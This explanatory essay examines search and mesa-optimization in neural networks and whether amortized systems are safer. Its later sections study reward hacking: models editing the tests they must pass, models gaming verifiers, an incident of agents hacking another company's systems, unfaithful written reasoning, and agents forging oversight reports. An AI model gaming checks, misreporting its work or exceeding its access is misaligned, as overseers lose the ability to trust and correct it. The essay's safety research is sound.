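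They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose learned value function differs slightly from the training reward. The reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the strength of a path's signal does not depend on its length. The network still usually chooses short routes because they connect box and target sooner.

That conclusion seems mostly right. The network generates alternatives, drops those that fail and keeps the one with the strongest signal, so the signal works as a score. But the preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search rather than the score, so the objective is only partly explicit.

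The result also fits Millidge's view of architecture better than it may seem to, because he had named the lack of recurrence as an obstacle and this network is recurrent. It goes through its three layers three times before every move. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, which has no recurrence.

### Rhymes

The evidence from language models is thinner. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and they found "rabbit" and "habit" both active inside the model at the line break, before it began the second line. The model then wrote a line leading up to "rabbit". When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

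The discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of this research, contains a smaller example. A model that answers a question with "An astronomer" has to anticipate "astronomer" to write "An" rather than "A".

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for rhyme planning in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, they could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. This information affected the output only in Gemma-3-27B, where replacing that state with the one from another couplet changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other models relied throughout on the last word of the first line. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui could not predict a token eight places ahead any better than from token frequencies alone.

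A rhyme chosen in advance gives the model something to write towards. Keeping two candidate rhymes active at once is closer to search, but these experiments don't show a model drafting several lines and choosing the best.

### Across forward passes

A language model adds each token it writes to the input for its next forward pass, so it can store intermediate results in the text and carry out computations longer than a single pass through its layers allows. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of intermediate steps can carry out a computation 60,000 layers long.

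In 2022, Millidge suggested that a mesa-optimizer could form across several passes, for instance by hiding information in the tokens. Millidge thought this would be hard to learn from ordinary next-word prediction, but noted that scratchpads and external memory exist to pass information along. Millidge also saw chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its steps, as a very basic form of planning. A commenter later observed that GPT-4 wrote better programs if it first wrote a plan. The commenter doubted that GPT-4 could explore a large tree of possibilities internally, but thought it could explore some of it through its own output.

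Developers have since gone beyond prompting and use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length in writing before they answer. Bush and colleagues mention an early example, DeepSeek-R1, which learned to correct itself as it reasoned. On a hard problem, a reasoning model may try one approach, find that it fails, and go back to try another, and it usually does better with more tokens.

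This is search carried out in text, and it matches Millidge's description of direct optimization much better than choosing a rhyme in advance does. Training has still shaped which approaches the model tries and how it judges them, so those parts of the search are amortized. The model also often has no separate objective function, only the task in the prompt and its own assessment of its progress.

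The written reasoning is also an unreliable record of what the model computes. A commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* discusses an arithmetic example in which Claude settled on the final number first and then worked out steps that would lead to it. Text that reads like a search may therefore be justifying an answer the model already had. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This makes it more important to know what happens inside a forward pass, but the rhyme experiments are little help because they cover smaller models and far easier tasks.

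### In the program around the model

Search can also happen outside the network. In the simplest case, a program collects many answers from a language model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the best one. A commenter gave this as an example of direct optimization. The commenter's example of the amortized alternative was training the language model against the same reward model.

Millidge wrote about such programs in an April 2023 essay, shortly after AutoGPT showed how easily a simple loop of code could turn a language model into an agent. The essay compares a scaffolded language model to a computer. The model is the processor, except that it operates on text instead of bits. Its context window, the text it can take in at once, is the working memory. A database of stored text is the disk, and the scaffold is the program.

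Millidge proposed measuring a language model's speed in operations of about 100 tokens each, and estimated that GPT-4 managed roughly one per second. He compared GPT-4, with its context of 8,000 tokens, to the Commodore 64, a home computer of the early 1980s. But a processor's instructions are exact, whereas an instruction to summarize a text has many acceptable results and a model may carry it out badly. Errors build up when a program chains many such steps, so Millidge expected long chains to need more reliable models and some form of error correction.

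One commenter on the comparison objected that a token is not a bit, since it can take 10,000 to 100,000 values and so holds about 13 to 17 bits. Millidge replied that a machine operating on meaning needs a unit suited to meaning, but agreed that the token was probably not the right one. Another objection was that the context resembles a processor's registers more than its main memory, because the model can use everything in it without loading it first. Millidge accepted that this was unclear, but thought it more important that computers have many levels of memory while scaffolded models had only two.

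Another commenter thought the term "scaffolded LLM" gives the model too much importance. In the commenter's view, the program determines what the whole system does and calls the model for certain steps, much as ordinary software calls the operating system. Millidge was not attached to the term.

This disagreement affects where to look for search. If the program controls the system, the search may be in ordinary code, where people can find it without examining the network. A commenter on the 2022 post imagined a planner in which a language model proposes steps and predicts their results, while the program scores these against a goal. The planner would choose an overall strategy first and then work down to individual moves. This design resembles AlphaGo's, with a language model in place of the policy and value networks.

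Current agents bear out much of the essay. They keep notes in files, use tools and make many model calls in parallel, and large teams of them now solve open mathematics problems. In many agents, however, the program is little more than a loop that runs the model's commands and returns the results. The model determines the next step, so the commenter's emphasis on the program has held up less well.

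Such agents still search. A coding agent, for example, changes code, runs the tests, checks which ones failed and tries again. The tests score each attempt and the agent can undo a bad one, so this process is selection in Demski's sense, whether or not the network itself contains an objective.

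## Whether amortized systems are safer

Learned networks still supply many of the candidates and judgements in all these forms of search, so it matters whether learned behaviour is safer than search. Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* makes four claims in favour of amortized systems.

Millidge's first argument is that amortized agents should be more predictable than planners. A planner with enough computing power can act in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before, whereas an amortized agent should stay near its training data, because neural networks generalize only so far beyond their examples. Millidge thought developers could predict an amortized agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations before deployment by using scaling laws, the smooth curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size and its data. He also thought such agents were much less likely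 to make sudden jumps in ability from very little data. He argued that if the training data make unsafe behaviour improbable, extra computing power makes the system safer, because the system uses it to match those data more closely.

Finally, a text model cannot supply knowledge that its training data lack, as in the example of the alignment textbook from 2100. Millidge allowed one exception, in which a model might reach a correct solution by misgeneralizing if it were capable enough to find one but not yet good enough at imitation to write what people would have written. Better models should do this less often.

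### What the label guarantees

One commenter replied that "Everything can be phrased as distribution modelling!" If someone had a dataset showing how a superintelligent AI should solve alignment, a network could copy it. The commenter thought Millidge was treating features of current networks as properties of a whole type of system. The chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations supports this, since it is amortized and still plays far better than most people. What an amortized system can do depends on where its training answers came from, so being amortized guarantees little by itself. The objection doesn't refute Millidge's claim about computing power, because that claim is conditional on the data.

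The claim that misgeneralization can be predicted before deployment is harder to defend. Another commenter agreed that misgeneralization should fall as models and datasets grow, but pointed out that nobody can predict exactly how it will fall without a list of all the unfamiliar situations, which is impossible to make. Scaling laws also describe average performance, and a model that fails completely in one situation in a million loses only 0.0001 percentage points of average accuracy. The curve would look the same whether that failure was harmless or disastrous.

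One commenter objected that extra computing power can produce new training data, including the outcomes a planner would find. The commenter concluded that to keep an agent trained on this data predictable, developers would have to remove the unwanted outcomes from the data, which might be as hard as removing them from a planner's search.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling, the simple search described earlier, keeps whichever of n answers a reward model scores highest. Its amortized counterpart is reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the two at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), shortly before Millidge's post.

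Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, and tracked the gold score. They measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the original one by d, the square root of the KL divergence between them. The gold score followed

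R(d) = d(α − β d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where the constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, because past some point the optimizer mostly finds answers that the proxy overrates. Setting the slopes to zero puts the peaks at d = α/(2β) and d = e^(α/β − 1). If the formulas hold that far out, all the improvement has gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

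A commenter on Millidge's post took the different formulas as evidence of a meaningful difference between the two kinds of optimization. But Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by this distance, because reinforcement learning requires a much larger distance for the same effect. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher gold peak, but amortizing the search did not prevent overoptimization.

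Best-of-n also stays closer to the original model than reinforcement learning does, contrary to what Millidge's first claim suggests. It chooses among n answers the model wrote, so it can make any answer at most n times as likely. If the model gives some answer once in a million attempts, best-of-100 returns it at most once in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. This comparison doesn't settle how planners in general behave, because some, such as AIXI, build their own options instead of choosing among a model's suggestions.

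Later work found the same pattern more widely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer, in theory and in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, is that the gain grows roughly as

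√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the optimizer may use. Read as a strict proportion, this means that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. The law held for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights sampled answers, but Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it on policies that were actually trained. So far, the limit seems to come from how much the reward model knows about people's preferences, whichever way one optimizes against it.

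### Large gains from few rewards

Reward-trained language models are a good test of the claim that sudden jumps are unlikely. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information-Theoretic Inefficiency?* (July 2026), Millidge tries to explain why this training, called reinforcement learning, works at all. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Pretraining, initial training to predict the next token, gets information from every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a text of 100,000 tokens could supply up to 1.7 million bits. Yet reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and can bring strong gains in as few as ten.

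Millidge's explanation is that the few bits reinforcement learning supplies are all about the task. Most of what a model learns by predicting text concerns wording and other details that hardly affect whether an attempt succeeds, and these drown out the useful part. Retraining a model on its own successful attempts by next-token prediction supplies far more bits than reinforcement learning but works less well.

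This works only if pretraining has already brought the model close to the required skill. Reinforcement learning from scratch is very inefficient, and agents needed millions of hours of play to learn simple Atari games. Millidge writes in a forum comment that developers usually continue pretraining on carefully chosen examples, a stage called mid-training, until the model succeeds in 10–20% of attempts. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the success rate to about 90%, or as high as errors in the checking allow.

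A 10% success rate is very useful to anyone who can check answers. If attempts are independent, 22 of them have a 90% chance of including at least one success. Part of the jump therefore consists of amortizing a search that the model and a checker could already do together.

The claim about sudden jumps holds for systems that learn from scratch but fails for the last stage of training a strong model. The gains are mostly confined to the rewarded tasks, but Millidge notes that a small change in a large model's parameters can greatly change its behaviour. A few thousand example conversations were enough to make models trained on trillions of tokens of internet text write like chatbots, and it is hard to get them to stop. Predictions of their behaviour based on the bulk of their training data would have been wrong.

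### Reward hacking

The July essay assumes, for the sake of argument, that the reward is correct, but Millidge had been worrying about incorrect rewards since early 2025. In *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (February 2025, reposted on LessWrong in March), he calls purely amortized pretrained models "an easy case for alignment" and warns that online reinforcement learning is producing hybrids of direct and amortized optimization. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.) He proposes continually measuring and correcting a model's values as it changes, much as a spacecraft corrects its course, because nobody can set them perfectly at the start.

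Millidge's use of "hybrid" is a change from 2022, when he classed policy-gradient training, the kind used on language models, as amortized. He does not explain the change. The training method is still of the same type, so the new label fits only if the trained models search while acting, which they appear to do when they reason in writing or work in a loop of tests.

*Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (April 2025) further explains why pretraining was the easy case. A pretrained model learns from human text and can generalize only a short distance from it, probably not far enough to reach reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become its training data, so it can move step by step to strategies far from anything people do.

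Millidge distinguishes two kinds of reward hack. One is intricate and works only in a specific situation, such as a sequence of joystick twitches that crashes an Atari emulator in a way that awards points. Larger models and more varied tasks should make these hacks rarer, for the same reasons that they reduce overfitting. The other kind is simple and works almost everywhere, such as editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass. Neural networks tend to favour simple solutions, which makes them more likely to find these hacks. Millidge says he was not very worried about reward hacking at first because his experience with Atari had misled him into overlooking the simple kind.

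He calls the behaviour that designers want "metastable", meaning it lasts only until training finds the hack, which gets more reward. Suppose a model solves coding tasks honestly in 40% of its attempts, but in one attempt in a thousand it edits the tests, which always works. The developers keep the successful attempts, train the model to imitate them, and repeat. Each round multiplies the odds of a hack by 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the two success rates stay the same, hacks make up 60% of attempts after eight rounds and 98% after twelve. A model trained only on the original attempts would still hack once in a thousand attempts, no matter how much computing power was used to train it.

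The claim that computing power improves safety holds for a fixed dataset of safe behaviour. It fails when the reward is flawed and the model generates its own data, because more training then leads to more reward hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (August 2026), Millidge argues that "hacking" is the wrong word, because the model has found the real maximum of the reward function it was given. The fault lies in the specification, and more optimization power makes it easier to find. His main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company's systems.

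The evidence mostly supports him. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* covers tasks in which models have to infer a general rule but can sometimes pass the checker without inferring it. Models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as GPT-5, took these shortcuts, while GPT-4o and other models without this training did not. Shortcuts were more common on harder tasks and when models used more computing power to answer. In training experiments, training with a checker that tested only the answers led to shortcuts, and training with one that also tested logically equivalent versions of the task eliminated them.

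By contrast, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models in small training runs learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for hacks. That may be because a hack earns no reward until a model happens to try it. Millidge finds it impressive that current models hack as little as they do.

### Millidge's remedies

Millidge proposes something like a legal system for training. A model can appeal, with evidence, when a task is impossible or its checker is broken. In the coding example, honest attempts at an impossible task never succeed, so every rewarded attempt is a hack. Verifiers train against the model, keep an archive of its past hacks and write new tests for its weak points. After each task the model reports any cheating, an idea Millidge takes from OpenAI's work on "confessions". Every report includes a probability, which is scored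 for accuracy, so a model whose appeals succeed 30% of the time does best by saying 30%. More powerful verifiers settle disagreements and audit some cases at random, and people make the final decisions.

The aim is to make cheating harder than doing the task. If verifiers caught 70% of the hacks in the example, hacks would succeed less often than honest attempts and would disappear. But Millidge admits that nobody checks the highest automatic verifier. He also admits that accurate probabilities show only that the parts of the system can predict one another, since they may all share a blind spot. An agent that broke into the computers running the system could also forge the reports.

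Millidge thinks the most fundamental limit is information. A model can produce and learn from endless attempts, while the verifiers have only a limited number of human judgements about what counts as cheating. Accuracy on those judgements isn't enough either. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that some verifiers trained to classify mathematical answers were more accurate than untrained ones but easier to hack during reinforcement learning.

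Millidge's last proposal returns to amortization. Developers would use reinforcement learning only to produce examples, label each one with its reward, its methods and any hacking, and then discard the agents. A new model would learn by imitation to produce attempts that match a description, and users would ask for successful attempts without hacking. Extra computing power would then go into matching the labelled examples, as in Millidge's 2022 argument. The model's safety would still depend on the data. If 2% of the examples labelled honest contain hacks that every verifier missed, a perfect imitator will hack in about 2% of its attempts when asked for honest work.

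### The textbook from 2100

The hardest test of the textbook argument has come from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, about 10,000 agents worked on it largely autonomously for 88 hours. They produced about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

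Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) covers a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on a proof for months and questions how OpenAI reached its result so quickly. Smithsonian Magazine raises the possibility that OpenAI's models used data from two mathematicians who were working on a similar breakthrough. If they did, the agents added less to what people already knew, but they still produced a proof that nobody had published.

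Millidge's 2022 reasoning implied that a model trained on human text would offer a plausible guess at what mathematicians might write. That reasoning still applies to a model that only imitates a fixed body of text. But developers now take models that sometimes succeed at a task, train them with rewards until they succeed reliably, and add their solutions to the next model's mid-training data. Millidge says companies include Lean, a proof checker, in this training for mathematics. Lean supplies information about which arguments are correct, which no collection of human guesses contains, and thousands of agents can search at run time for an argument that passes its check.

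No such checker exists for a textbook that solves alignment. Millidge notes that outside settings like chess, the reward has to rest on human judgement somewhere, and people's time is expensive. He also describes spending a weekend, without such a checker, encouraging a model to work on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another famous open problem. The model kept producing supposed new results and promising reformulations, and after a day he began to suspect that it was repeating itself without making progress. He found this very hard to detect without deep knowledge of the field.

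Skills carry over from tasks with a checker to tasks without one. Millidge reports that training on coding tasks and logic puzzles also improves the proofs models write in ordinary language. It is unclear whether this would extend to alignment, where even experts might not recognize a correct solution.
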